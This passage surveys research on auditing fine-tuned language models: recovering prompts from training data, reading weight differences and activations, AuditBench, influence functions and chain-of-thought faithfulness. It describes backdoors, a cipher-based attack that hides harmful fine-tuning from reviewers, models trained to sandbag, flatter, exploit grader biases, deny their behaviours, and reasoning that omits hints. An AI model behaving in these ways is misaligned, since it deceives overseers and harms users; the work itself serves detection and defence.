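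OPRO works much like GEPA: GPT-5.4-mini reads examples and revises the prompts. It wrote clear prompts about solving number puzzles, but they fitted the data worse than no prompt. In another test, where the original prompt told the model to use only the digits 6 and 7, both OPRO and SALVE stated that rule in all five runs. When an instruction is evident in the answers, having a language model read them may be enough to recover it. Greedy Coordinate Gradient had a lower loss than OPRO on this data too (0.334 against 0.429), although its strings were mostly gibberish.

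### From the data to the trained model

A recovered prompt can show how a dataset was produced without predicting what training on it will do. SALVE also named the animal in data from the two Llama 3 models that had barely changed under the standard training recipe. For a safety check, flagging such data is a better error than missing it, because the same data did change the models once the recipe was adjusted.

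The prompts followed the trained model's behaviour more closely when the researchers diluted each Qwen dataset by replacing part of it with random numbers, or with numbers from a model that had no animal preference. SALVE began to name the animal in about the same mixtures where the trained model began to prefer it. But the filler was also number sequences, so the test doesn't show how well SALVE would find one small source in a large, varied collection.

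Hu and colleagues tested SALVE on an attack in which someone first teaches a model a cipher with harmless examples, then trains it on harmful answers written in the cipher. A reviewer who doesn't know the cipher can't read the second dataset. The researchers ran SALVE on 317 of these answers, using the model that had learned the cipher. For each of four ciphers and two models, at least one of four runs produced a prompt that a judge model classed as harmful or as referring to harmful topics. In a control with models that had not learned the cipher, all but one of the prompts were generic.

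Some of these detections would be hard to act on. The prompts from Qwen2.5-14B often asked openly for help with crimes, but those from Gemma 4 31B were often safety statements, such as an instruction to avoid promoting illegal activities. The judge counted these statements as references to harmful topics, but a reviewer who read only the prompt might conclude that the data taught the model to refuse, when it taught the opposite. Hu and colleagues suspect that Gemma's own safety training affected how it put the vectors into words.

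### Data that no prompt produced

The proof doesn't apply if something other than a prompt gave the original model its preference. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) describes one such case, in which researchers train a vector to make certain answers more probable and add it to the model's activations while it generates text. Hu and colleagues made number sequences this way for nine animals and three models and ran SALVE 108 times, but only 22 of the final prompts named the animal.

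In another 36 runs, SALVE considered a prompt that named the animal but rejected it for one with a lower loss. A more thorough search might not have helped in those runs, because the less informative prompt scored better. The count of 22 is generous, since it includes any mention of the animal. For example, one prompt from the eagle data is a long list of eagles, owls, falcons and hawks, and one from the dog data asks for a sentence containing "dog", "cat", "owner", "park" and "play".

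SALVE did better with existing preference pairs from Tulu 2.5, which Hu and colleagues had selected using an instruction to be flattering or misaligned. They prove that this instruction minimises the loss for a version of DPO that treats each preference as a probability, but not that it is the only prompt that does. In their experiments, they used the ordinary DPO loss and ran SALVE three times for each trait on each of five models.

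They then tested whether the recovered prompts would help someone predict the effect of training. Claude Sonnet 5 read each prompt and listed the five behaviours that training on the data would most likely instil. In a separate run, the same model judged whether any of the five matched the real trait. They repeated this ten times for each prompt and scored it by the fraction of runs that produced a match. The average score was 0.65 for flattery and 0.75 for misalignment. A simpler version of SALVE, which samples complete prompts and keeps the best, averaged 0.46 and 0.44, although it had named the animal just as often as the full version in the first experiment.

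Prompts recovered from randomly chosen pairs nearly always scored zero. In the one exception, the recovered prompt was empty, but the auditor still guessed flattery in four of its ten attempts. With five guesses and no information from the prompt, it presumably listed common faults of language models. A middling score for flattery may therefore be partly luck, but luck is a less likely explanation for the perfect scores from all three runs with OLMo-3-7B.

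A single run of the search can produce a misleading prompt. With the same flattery data and the same small OLMo model, one run produced a prompt about agreeing with everything the user says, while another produced a prompt for "mean" remarks. The auditor identified flattery every time from the first prompt and never from the second. A developer should run the search several times and be wary when the results disagree.

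### When words do not cover the change

Unlike the preference data, ordinary fine-tuning data may have no short instruction behind it. Suppose the rail company trains its assistant on 5,000 questions about departure times. A recovered prompt might include instructions to answer briefly and give times in the 24-hour format, but no short text could contain the timetable. A reader would learn something true about the data but might not realise that the timetable, its main content, was missing from the prompt.

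A developer could get some warning of this by also fine-tuning the model and comparing its loss on held-out examples with the original model's loss under the recovered prompt. A large gap would mean that the prompt had missed much of what training taught. The prompt could still be uninformative if the gap were small, as GBDA's strings show. Hu and colleagues tested only datasets built to have a hidden effect, and they expect a single prompt to capture only the most prominent effects of messier data, at best. They suggest using several prompts, each fitted to a different part of the dataset.

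An optimized prompt can also be used in place of training by reward. In *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) used GEPA to find system prompts that earned high rewards in three tasks with flawed scoring rules. In one task, the rule rewarded agreeing with the delusions of trusting users but not of sceptical ones. The resulting prompt told the model to check its notes on whether the user usually consulted professionals or followed advice blindly, and to confirm or reject the user's suspicion accordingly. Models trained by reward on this task very rarely mentioned this distinction in their written reasoning.

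In two of the three tasks, however, no prompt earned as much reward as fine-tuning. Some strategies may be hard to put into words, or GEPA may have failed to find a prompt that describes them. Biddulph and Carroll narrowed the gap by giving GEPA examples from a model already trained by reward, which suggests that the shortfall came partly from the search. They also found that a prompt may omit an exploit that the model already uses without being asked, since a recovered prompt describes what has to change from the original model's behaviour.

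GEPA did worse still in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026), where it searched for an instruction that would make Qwen3-8B endorse users' actions when people had endorsed them. After about 8,000 evaluations, it had not found one that beat the original. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) distinguishes between which behaviours a method can express and how efficiently its search finds them, and a limit in either could explain this failure. People's judgements about when to endorse an action may depend on too many details to fit in a short instruction, or a better search might find one that works.

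A prompt could also describe the data perfectly without indicating how training will generalise. For the insecure code in the previous section, an instruction to write programs with hidden security holes might fit the answers at least as well as one that calls the assistant evil. Only the second would lead a reader to expect a model that praises Nazis, but the loss on code does not favour it. Hu and colleagues propose using text search to study emergent misalignment but have not yet done so.

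## Reading what fine-tuning changed in the weights

People who download a fine-tuned model often get its weights but not the data used to fine-tune it. If they also have the original model, they can subtract its weights from the fine-tuned ones. This difference contains everything fine-tuning changed, but it consists of millions or billions of numbers. Since 2025, researchers have built several kinds of tools that describe such differences in words. The tools work surprisingly well on models with one simple change, but much less well on models with more complicated changes.

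### Why the raw numbers say little

The numbers in an adapter are partly arbitrary. An adapter adds the product BA to a frozen matrix. Suppose B is the column (2, 4) and A is the row (3, 1), so the product is [[6, 2], [12, 4]]. Halving B to (1, 2) and doubling A to (6, 2) changes all four stored numbers but leaves the product, and therefore the model's behavior, exactly the same.

Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) point out in *W2T* that one update can be split this way in infinitely many ways, so a program that learns from the stored numbers may learn about the split instead of the update. They first convert each adapter to a standard form that is the same for every split, then train a transformer on the result. The transformer can classify adapters by their attributes and predict how well they perform, but it does not describe in words what an adapter does.

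Checking whether an adapter is suspicious may not require a description of what it changed. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) presents a method for finding backdoors, which are behaviours that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. The method computes five statistics from the weights, without running the model, and flags adapters with unusual values, since a backdoor tends to concentrate the change in a few directions. On 500 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B, 100 of them with backdoors, it was 97 per cent accurate with a false positive rate below 2 per cent. On a public website where one adapter in a thousand had a backdoor, a false positive rate of 2 per cent would still produce about 20 false alarms for each real case, and none of the alarms would indicate what the backdoor did.

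*Watch the Weights* (2025) also starts from the weights alone, but uses them to monitor a model as it runs. Its method detected a median of 99.8 per cent of backdoor uses, and 91.0 per cent of queries about material that a model had been trained to forget.

Tools developed on adapters may not work on models whose weights were all fine-tuned. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that training an adapter and fine-tuning all the weights produce weight matrices with very different structures, even when the adapter performs as well.

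### Training a model to describe its own change

Goel and colleagues have the fine-tuned model describe how its own weights changed. They reasoned that because a model already uses its changed weights to choose words, a little training might enable it to do this. Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, needs many weight differences whose correct descriptions are known. To make one, they pick a topic such as Harry Potter, have a model answer questions as a fan of it, and fine-tune a copy of the original model on the answers.

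They then train one further adapter to work with all the copies. Write Mᵢ for a copy, yᵢ for its topic, q for the question "What topic were you trained on?" and A for the new adapter. Training adjusts A to minimise the average over all copies of

−log p(yᵢ | q), computed by Mᵢ with A added

while the copies stay fixed. To examine an unfamiliar model fine-tuned from the same original, an auditor adds A to it and asks the question.

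Goel and colleagues made 4,760 copies, trained A on 4,660 of them and tested it on the remaining 100. Each copy mentioned its topic only if the user's message began with a particular three-digit code, and otherwise answered like an ordinary assistant. In a separate experiment, they trained each copy on 100 news stories that elaborated on the same headline without stating it, and the adapter had to supply the headline. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows average grades for Qwen3-4B.

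| Method | Hidden topic | News headline |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the fine-tuned model directly | 1.21 | 1.00 |
| Adapter trained on topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Adapter trained on headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |

Asking 20 varied questions without the code scored only 1.38 on the hidden topics. The adapter did about as well as an investigator who knew the code and asked 20 questions with it. The adapter also scored 4.66 when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code, a kind of trigger it wasn't trained on. But each adapter was almost useless on the other task, so each had learned to answer only one question about one kind of change.

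It also could not find the triggers. When Goel and colleagues trained an adapter to name the code instead of the topic, it got none of the 100 test cases right on any of five models. They suggest that triggers may be inherently harder to report, because a model can reveal a hidden behaviour just by starting to behave that way, but to name the trigger it has to work backwards through whatever detects the trigger. They compare this to a program that outputs "yes" only if a scrambled version of its input matches a stored value. Anyone who reads the program can see that it might output "yes", but not which input makes it do so.

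A participant in an online discussion of the work by Goel and colleagues describes a less successful approach, which was to train a soft prompt to make the original model behave like the fine-tuned one, then try to interpret the prompt's vectors. With the soft prompt, the two models behaved very similarly, but the interpretation resembled neither the real change nor the trigger.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, kept the basic design but broadened it considerably, building nearly 700 models with eight kinds of planted behaviour, including backdoors, harmful roles, deliberate underperformance and odd habits that appeared in only a small part of the training data. They also added a round of DPO that favoured accurate reports over invented ones. Larger models gained more from the method. On new behaviours of familiar kinds, accuracy rose from 37.7 per cent with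 a Qwen3 model of 0.6 billion weights to 77.3 per cent with one of 14 billion.

A rank-1 adapter on a single layer of the larger model achieved 68.9 per cent of the full adapter's performance. An adapter this small has very little capacity to learn how to decode weights, so Shenoy and colleagues think the model already holds the information in a usable form and the adapter mostly gets the model to put it into words. But when the adapter is applied to a model without any of the planted behaviours, the model tends to falsely report behaviours from the adapter's training set.

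Building hundreds of models to train an adapter on takes a lot of compute, and the adapter soon memorises them. *WaXup* (Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé, 2026) gets more examples by taking weighted averages of pairs of models. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of two models fine-tuned from the same original, the mixture λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂, with λ between 0 and 1, generally shows both behaviours to some degree, and the adapter learns to describe both. This requires no further fine-tuning and makes the adapter less dependent on settings such as the rank or learning rate used to fine-tune the model being examined.

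Boëlle and colleagues also tested their method on models fine-tuned for real language tasks, such as translating from Gujarati to Marathi. With rank-1 adapters on Gemma 3 1B, the average grade rose from 3.95 to 4.24. The 90 test models were fine-tuned on new examples, but the adapter's training had already included another model for each of their tasks. The high grades therefore show that it can recognise a familiar task in unfamiliar weights, which is easier than describing an unfamiliar task.

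*LoRAcles* feeds the weights of an adapter into a separate language model, which answers questions about them. The researchers fine-tune adapters on small sets of ordinary documents, rather than on invented behaviours, then train the reading model to answer questions about those documents. This takes little enough compute that they used up to 100,000 adapters, and results kept improving as the number grew. The method can detect the changes left by subliminal learning without the training data, which SALVE needs for this. It is also the first to have some success at stating triggers defined by meaning, and it can describe some behaviours from full fine-tuning. However, its answers tend to include made-up claims and cover only the most prominent changes, which limits its use on models that have learned more than one narrow thing.

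### Reading activations

Other tools examine activations, the internal values that a model computes as it processes a text. Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can change these values even when the text has nothing to do with that subject. Minder and colleagues describe this effect in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). Wang and colleagues at Northeastern University used a version of Minder's test in which the original and fine-tuned models both read the opening tokens of 10,000 passages of web text. The program subtracts the original model's activations at a middle layer from the fine-tuned model's and averages the result over the passages. It then inserts this average difference into a model's computation to translate the difference into words. If the travel assistant had been trained on its thousand French answers, the words might include "French"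 or "Paris", even though the passages were about neither.

The method needs both models but no training data and no guess about the behaviour. It produces a list of words, which an auditor must still turn into a claim about what fine-tuning changed. For example, "Paris" could come from training on French, on travel or on French travel.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to act as oracles, which take another model's activations as input and answer any question about them in ordinary language. In one demonstration, the other model had learned to play a game in which it hints at a secret word without saying it. The oracle stated both the aim of the game and the word, "tree". Oracles trained on more varied tasks did better, including on questions very unlike those they were trained on.

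It can be hard to tell how an oracle reached a correct answer. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that text alone. In the word game, someone who read only the hints might also guess "tree". An answer obtained this way is not evidence that the oracle found what fine-tuning changed.

Researchers have traced emergent misalignment to particular parts of the activations. The OpenAI study that trained GPT-4o on bad advice used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many components, only a few of which are active at once. People can label a component by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. The researchers compared components before and after fine-tuning and found several they called misaligned personas. One, labelled a toxic persona, controlled the misbehaviour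 most strongly. Strengthening it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in a misaligned model reduced them.

Changing the component changed the answers, which is better evidence than a list of words. It also gives a common explanation for datasets that look unrelated, such as insecure code and bad advice about cars. But the researchers already knew which behaviour they wanted to explain, while an auditor with an unfamiliar model would have to decide which of the many changed components mattered.

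### Frontier models and small networks

In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues reported that GPT-6 Astra could read weights without special training. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, recount their claims and the dispute that followed. Astra reportedly identified what small networks had been trained to do from their raw weights, wrote working networks from a description of a task, and repaired a language model with 0.8 billion weights by editing a small fraction of them. The Alan Turing Institute repeated the test on networks that play games and confirmed that Astra could identify them. Astra did no better than chance when the weights in each matrix were shuffled, so it had been using their arrangement.

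Critics objected that the report combined two abilities. Astra read the small networks directly, but it worked on the language model by writing code and testing each edit. Others argued that simple inspection could match the results on small networks.

Liu and Yang separated these abilities in an experiment. They trained networks of 105 to 38,401 weights to predict deaths among simulated patients with a type of brain haemorrhage. Most of the networks contained a planted relationship, such as a risk that began to climb once a laboratory value passed 6. Astra had to explain each network and write a simple formula that reproduced its predictions. Liu and Yang counted a relationship as recovered if it appeared in the formula with the right direction and at least half its true strength. In some runs the weights were in the prompt and Astra had no tools. In others it had a calculator that held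 either the weights or only a function that returned the network's predictions.

| Weights in the network | Weights in prompt, no tools | Calculator with weights | Calculator with predictions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 353 | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 | not tested |
| 1,217 | 5 of 6 | not tested | not tested |
| 2,817 | not tested | 6 of 6 | not tested |
| 3,457 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| 11,009 | not tested | 6 of 6 | not tested |
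| 38,401 | not tested | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Astra could read very small networks. When Liu and Yang reordered the internal units of two networks and reversed the signs of half of them, which changed every weight but none of the predictions, Astra found the same relationships. When the network had 3,457 weights and Astra had no tools, its results varied widely between runs. In the runs that failed, Astra wrote that it could not carry out the calculations it had planned, and instead described how the network behaved around one typical patient.

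With a calculator, Astra recovered every planted relationship, and seeing the weights made no measurable difference. The same was true when Liu and Yang trained a network on records that missed many deaths among women farmers over 65. Astra identified that group in all six runs with a calculator, including three without access to the weights. At these network sizes, its apparent ability to read weights was mostly an ability to run good experiments. A short script also found the group in under a second, but it got the age limit wrong, and Liu and Yang had designed its search knowing what kind of group to look for.

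These results are a poor guide to language models. The largest network has less than a third as many parameters as a rank-16 adapter for one 4096 by 4096 matrix, and is about 200,000 times smaller than a model with eight billion weights. The clinical networks also take at most 20 numbers as input, so a program can vary each one and observe the effect, but nobody can try every text that might trigger a language model. *Weight Oracles* (2026) comes somewhat closer by fine-tuning a model with three billion weights to diagnose small transformers, including those with backdoors, while ordinary code does the arithmetic.

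### Comparing tools on AuditBench

AuditBench (Sheshadri et al., 2026) tests auditing tools on 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user, opposing AI regulation or secretly favouring a country's interests. Some models learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents that described it. All were then trained not to admit the behaviour when asked.

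The investigator is a language model that can chat with each model and use one of the tools. It succeeds if any of its ten guesses is right. Shenoy and colleagues report that it succeeded 59 per cent of the time with an introspection adapter, 53 per cent with the next-best tool, and 44 per cent with the best of the earlier tools that examine a model's internals. The next-best tool used only the model's inputs and outputs, much as Astra used only the predictions of a clinical network. Access to weights or activations does not guarantee that a tool will find more than careful questioning would.

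The 59 per cent is also a generous figure, because nine of the ten guesses can be wrong. WaXup used a stricter measure on AuditBench, the share of individual answers that name the behaviour, and a smaller model, Qwen3-14B. Averaging models raised that share by 4.7 points, from roughly 15 to 20 per cent. (*LoRAcles* also claims the best results on the benchmark.)

How someone planted a behaviour affects which tools can find it. *svd on weight differences for model auditing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a method that picks out the main directions in a weight difference. The method got strong results on models trained on documents but did little better than the baseline on models trained on conversations. WaXup gained most on models trained on conversations, and only 0.36 points on one group trained on documents.

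Shenoy and colleagues also tested their adapter on models outside AuditBench. Nine of these had learned to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher, an attack that SALVE tries to detect from the training data. A program summarised the adapter's answers into five guesses for each attempt, and 57.8 per cent of attempts included the right behaviour. The adapter's answers described compliance with harmful requests but never mentioned a cipher, so an auditor would not have learned how to reproduce the behaviour.

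Another model had learned dozens of habits that exploit the biases of an automated grader. It admitted to 2 of 52 such habits when asked directly, and to 16 with the adapter. It never said that it was trying to please the grader, the reason for all of them. For two models trained to underperform deliberately, 33.0 per cent of the adapter's answers mentioned something like deliberate underperformance, but so did 15.8 per cent of its answers about models without that training. An auditor could use the difference between those rates as a warning, but a single answer would be weak evidence.

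### Whether planted behaviours are too easy to find

Almost all of this evidence comes from model organisms, which are models deliberately fine-tuned to show a chosen behaviour. Companies train their products on much more varied material. A single narrow dataset may push the weights and activations in one consistent direction that a tool can easily detect, while ordinary training may leave many overlapping changes. If so, scores on planted behaviours overstate how well the tools would work on commercial models. Minder and colleagues found traces that give some support to this objection, and they suggested mixing ordinary conversations into the training data to make model organisms more realistic.

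In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang and colleagues tested how much the method of making a model organism affects what tools can find in it. They compared each organism with its original model on general knowledge, conversation, written reasoning and activations. Many organisms had damage unrelated to the planted behaviour. In one published collection, the models' written reasoning got 46.7 per cent of the original's score for naturalness. Retraining the same behaviours with DPO largely repaired this.

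Across 19 models with harmless planted quirks, a tool called the logit lens, which converts activations directly into likely next words, worked better on models that had stayed closer to the original. Its success had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the models' general knowledge. Damage to the models had made the behaviours harder to find, which does not fit the simple version of the objection.

Wang and colleagues then trained models to have medical biases about gender, age or race. The racial bias, for example, led a model to recommend low doses for Asian patients. Among models with this bias, the activations revealed more about it when the model had kept more of its medical knowledge. Gender-biased models that had stayed better at conversation revealed less about their bias in their activations. Tools that work on a model's internals helped an investigator find the racial bias, but one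 of them, which pushes activations towards honesty, made the age bias harder to find.

Activation differences revealed almost nothing about any of the three, even in models trained without added conversations. The models were trained only on which answer to choose when a certain kind of patient appeared, which may be why the bias did not show up when they processed unrelated web text. Narrow training therefore doesn't always leave the readable traces that Minder and colleagues describe. The findings about the tools are correlations, so they do not establish that a model's realism caused the difference.

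Goel and colleagues use planted behaviours because a tool's answer can only be marked right or wrong if someone knows the truth in advance, and nobody has a full list of what ordinary training taught a model. That is a good reason to test tools on model organisms, but it does not show that the scores apply to other models. Results have been weaker in more complicated cases. Tests on the model with dozens of habits revealed less than a third of them. Shenoy and colleagues also tested whether an adapter could report a behaviour that was in the original model before the adapter's training began. For two behaviours, the share of correct answers fell from 22 and 26 per cent to 8 and 10 per cent.

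### No guarantee of completeness

Suppose an auditor adds an introspection adapter to the rail company's fine-tuned assistant and gets a report that the assistant answers in French. The auditor can check this by asking some questions in English. If the answers are in French, the report is true, but fine-tuning may also have caused changes that the report omits, such as recommending one hotel chain whenever a user mentions a honeymoon.

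An auditor could give the original model the recovered description as a system prompt and compare its answers with the assistant's. This would expose some omissions, but only if the auditor thought to ask about honeymoons. Trying all one thousand three-digit codes is easy, but a trigger could be any phrase. A clean report doesn't rule out hidden behaviour either, because the tools that are best at finding behaviours tend to report the most prominent ones and can also report some that don't exist.

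An engineer can confirm that a log contains the full text of a prompt by inspecting the software, without understanding the model. The saved weights are also a complete record, but when a tool summarizes them in a few sentences, no comparable check can show that the summary left nothing out.

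## Whether a prompt explains an output

Having a model's complete prompt and weights is not enough to show why it gave a particular answer. Both always contribute to the answer, and which one explains it depends on what the answer is compared with. Suppose a developer's prompt instructs a travel assistant to answer in French. If the assistant stops answering in French when the developer deletes the instruction, the instruction explains the difference. If a second model receives the same prompt and tends to answer in English, the difference must come from the weights.

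A good explanation of an answer should identify what would have changed it and let a reader predict what the model will do in new cases. Researchers call a version of the second requirement simulatability. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) describes it as enough detail for an outside observer to reproduce the model's prediction. An account can meet one requirement without the other. A traveller who notices that the assistant always answers in French can predict the language of the next answer without knowing whether a prompt or fine-tuning is responsible. An engineer who finds that deleting one comma changed an answer knows what caused that change, but may not be able to predict how another comma would affect the output.

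### Deleting parts of the prompt

Deleting an instruction and running the model again is easy when the prompt is one line long. It is harder when the software has inserted a long article and an investigator wants to know which of its sentences led to the answer. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, automate the test:

1. Remove a random selection of the sentences, on average half of them.
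2. Run the model on what is left and compute the probability p of its original answer.
3. Convert p to log(p / (1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit and so suits a linear model better.
4. Repeat this with other selections, then fit a linear model to the results.

The linear model has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

where vᵢ is 1 if sentence i is in the prompt and 0 if it isn't. The number wᵢ is that sentence's score. The fitting method favours solutions in which most scores are zero, because usually only a few sentences matter to any one statement. This keeps the number of runs low. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough to score 98 sentences, and two of them appeared to account for most of the effect.

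To check the scores, Cohen-Wang and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the log-probability of the answer fell. For example, if the probability drops from 0.8 to 0.1, the fall is log 8, or about 2.1. They tested two small models on question answering and news summaries. With 32 runs, their method matched or beat the alternatives, including deleting one sentence at a time. Scoring sentences by the model's attention weights worked nearly as well with Llama-3-8B but poorly with Phi-3-mini.

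A sentence can cause an answer without supporting it. Suppose a timetable page states that the 14:10 train runs only on Sundays, and the assistant recommends that train for a Tuesday. A search for supporting evidence would find nothing, but a deletion test would identify the sentence the model misread. If no sentence has a high score, the answer probably came from the weights. Deletion also works well for finding planted instructions. In tests by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, instructions hidden in the inserted text had the highest score more than 95 per cent of the time when they changed the answer.

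### Sentences that work together

A linear model adds up separate effects, so it can mislead when the effect of one sentence depends on another. In an invented example, the travel assistant's prompt contains "Gold card holders can cancel free of charge" and "This traveller holds a Gold card." The assistant has a 90 per cent probability of offering free cancellation when both sentences are present, and a 10 per cent probability otherwise.

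Deleting either the first or the second sentence lowers the probability from 90 to 10 per cent. The rule about Gold cards has no effect when a traveller's prompt mentions no card, but someone who tried only these single deletions might conclude that each sentence has a large effect on its own, and so expect the rule to produce free cancellation for that traveller too.

Deleting one sentence at a time can also hide a cause. Suppose the two sentences both state, in different words, that this ticket is refundable, and either is enough to bring the probability of a refund offer to 90 per cent. Deleting just one leaves the probability unchanged, so neither seems to matter. We have to delete both to see that the answer depended on them.

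The table shows the invented probabilities as percentages, next to the predictions of the linear model that best fits the four combinations.

| Sentences in the prompt | Both needed: actual | Both needed: linear model | Either enough: actual | Either enough: linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 90 | 75 | 90 | 96 |
| First only | 10 | 25 | 90 | 75 |
| Second only | 10 | 25 | 90 | 75 |
| Neither | 10 | 4 | 10 | 25 |

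In both cases the linear model gives each sentence a score of about 2.2. A reader therefore can't tell from the scores alone whether the answer needs both sentences or just one, which determines what the next deletion will do. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also check how well their scores rank the results of new random deletions, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The linear model would get 0.82 in both invented cases, so a good ranking does not rule out interactions between sentences.

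In the Antarctica example, the two important sentences had roughly additive effects, and the rankings were good across the three datasets. Interactions between sentences may be uncommon when a model looks up facts in an article. A system prompt full of conditions and exceptions is probably a harder case. An investigator could test for interactions by deleting sentences in pairs, but 98 sentences make 4,753 pairs.

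### Tracing an answer to training examples

The equivalent test for weights is to remove a training example, train the model again and see whether the answer changes. Nobody can do this for millions of examples, so researchers estimate the result with influence functions, which Koh and Liang adapted to deep learning in 2017. For a training example z and an answer z′, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the estimate as

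I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The gradient ∇L(z) measures how the loss L on z changes as each weight moves slightly, and ∇L(z′) does the same for z′, the answer under investigation. If the same small change in the weights lowers both losses, training on z probably made the answer more likely. The Hessian H measures the curvature of the average training loss, which determines how far the weights would move if z were missing from the training data.

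In a model with one weight, the gradients and the curvature are ordinary numbers. If the gradients are 2 and 3 and the curvature is 4, the influence is 2 × 3 / 4 = 1.5. With 1,000 training examples, leaving out example z would raise the loss on the answer by about 1.5 / 1,000, or 0.0015.

For a model with eight billion weights, H would have 64 billion billion entries, so practical methods approximate it or leave it out. GradSim leaves H out and compares compressed versions of the two gradients. TrackStar estimates the curvature from the gradients themselves. K-FAC approximates H layer by layer. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) explains that K-FAC assumes a layer's inputs are independent of the gradients at its outputs. EK-FAC refines K-FAC by correcting its estimate of the curvature in each direction.

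The formula would be an approximation even with the exact Hessian, because it assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, and developers rarely train that long. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) describes the method as a local analysis of what happens when an example counts for slightly more or less, which is a smaller change than removing it. Influence functions can also miss the effects of groups of examples. If a developer removed one of the 90 training answers that matched Hitler's biography, the other 89 would probably produce the same persona, just as deleting one of two equivalent sentences from a prompt leaves the answer unchanged.

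Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence methods find the right training sentences. They chose a property, such as the reflexive in "The boy hurt himself", and trained one GPT-2-style model on a full text collection and another on the same collection without the sentences that had the property. They kept the test sentences that only the model trained on the full collection got right, since the removed sentences had evidently made the difference there. Each method then picked the ten most influential training sentences for each test sentence. Up to 86 per cent of the sentences picked had the property for constructions like "There are few cars", but at most 30 per cent did for reflexives and 35 per cent for facts about the world. A keyword search scored 100 per cent on reflexives but did worse than the best influence method on facts.

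Many of the other sentences were less directly relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive, but it could still help a model learn which pronouns go with "boy". For facts learned from Wikipedia, 66 per cent of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France. When the researchers removed the sentences that mentioned both, and many that mentioned one, accuracy on well-supported facts fell only 3.2 points, from 20.5 per cent. For many facts, there may be no small set of training sentences that explains why the model knows them.

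These models were small and each was trained only once, but results for larger models have also been mixed. Sindlinger and colleagues report that when Ruis and colleagues applied EK-FAC to models with 7 and 35 billion weights, documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55 per cent of cases. Software such as *Bergson* (2026) can now spread the calculations for models with billions of weights over several machines, so the amount of computation is becoming less of an obstacle, but reliability is still a problem. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) notes that repeating an EK-FAC calculation with the same settings sometimes gives different results.

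### The reasons that models give

Asking the model would be much simpler, but Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that the reasoning many models write before they answer often doesn't mention what in the prompt mattered. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) recounts how they biased prompts by attributing an answer to an authority, or by giving solved examples in which the position of the right answer followed a pattern. The models' answers shifted accordingly, but their explanations didn't mention the bias.

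Developers have since trained models to reason at length, but their reasoning still omits influences on their answers. In 2025, Chen and colleagues added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Young extended the test to 12 open-weight models and 498 questions, counting a hint as influential if the model switched to the wrong answer the hint suggested. The models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 69.7 per cent of the 10,276 such cases. Rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The table gives the results for the hints that consisted of added text.

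| Hint | Acknowledged, per cent |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5 |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9 |
| Tags in the question mark this as the answer key | 69.9 |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7 |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access to the key | 79.4 |

The models acknowledged hints that involved breaking rules more often than hints that applied social pressure, but the rates depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8 per cent of the hints in this test, nearly twice the figure from Chen and colleagues, possibly because Young's hints were more explicit. Scoring the same answers another way raised the overall average to 82.6 per cent.

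People who see only the final answer miss even more. By a rough keyword count, the reasoning mentioned the hint in about 87.5 per cent of cases and the final answer in about 28.6 per cent. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), a related analysis, reports that in 11.8 per cent of cases neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged the hint.

Most of these hints were plain statements next to the question, but agents also pick up information from emails, notes and web pages. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether the location and form of the information matter. They gave 15 open-weight models evidence of someone's preferences, such as liberal or conservative politics, and a task to which those preferences might be relevant. One task concerned a county board's vote on resettling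 Afghan refugees. The evidence appeared in either the user's message or a tool result, and was either a plain summary or raw material, such as an email chain, from which the model had to infer the preference.

When an answer followed the preference, the researchers checked whether the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer. All 15 models stated this less often when the evidence came from a tool result rather than a user message, and when they had to infer the preference. The gap between user messages and tool results ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The reasoning was therefore least informative about tool results, which users often don't see. A system prompt that required models to attribute information to its source narrowed the difference in unstated tailoring between the two channels on seven models but widened it on four.

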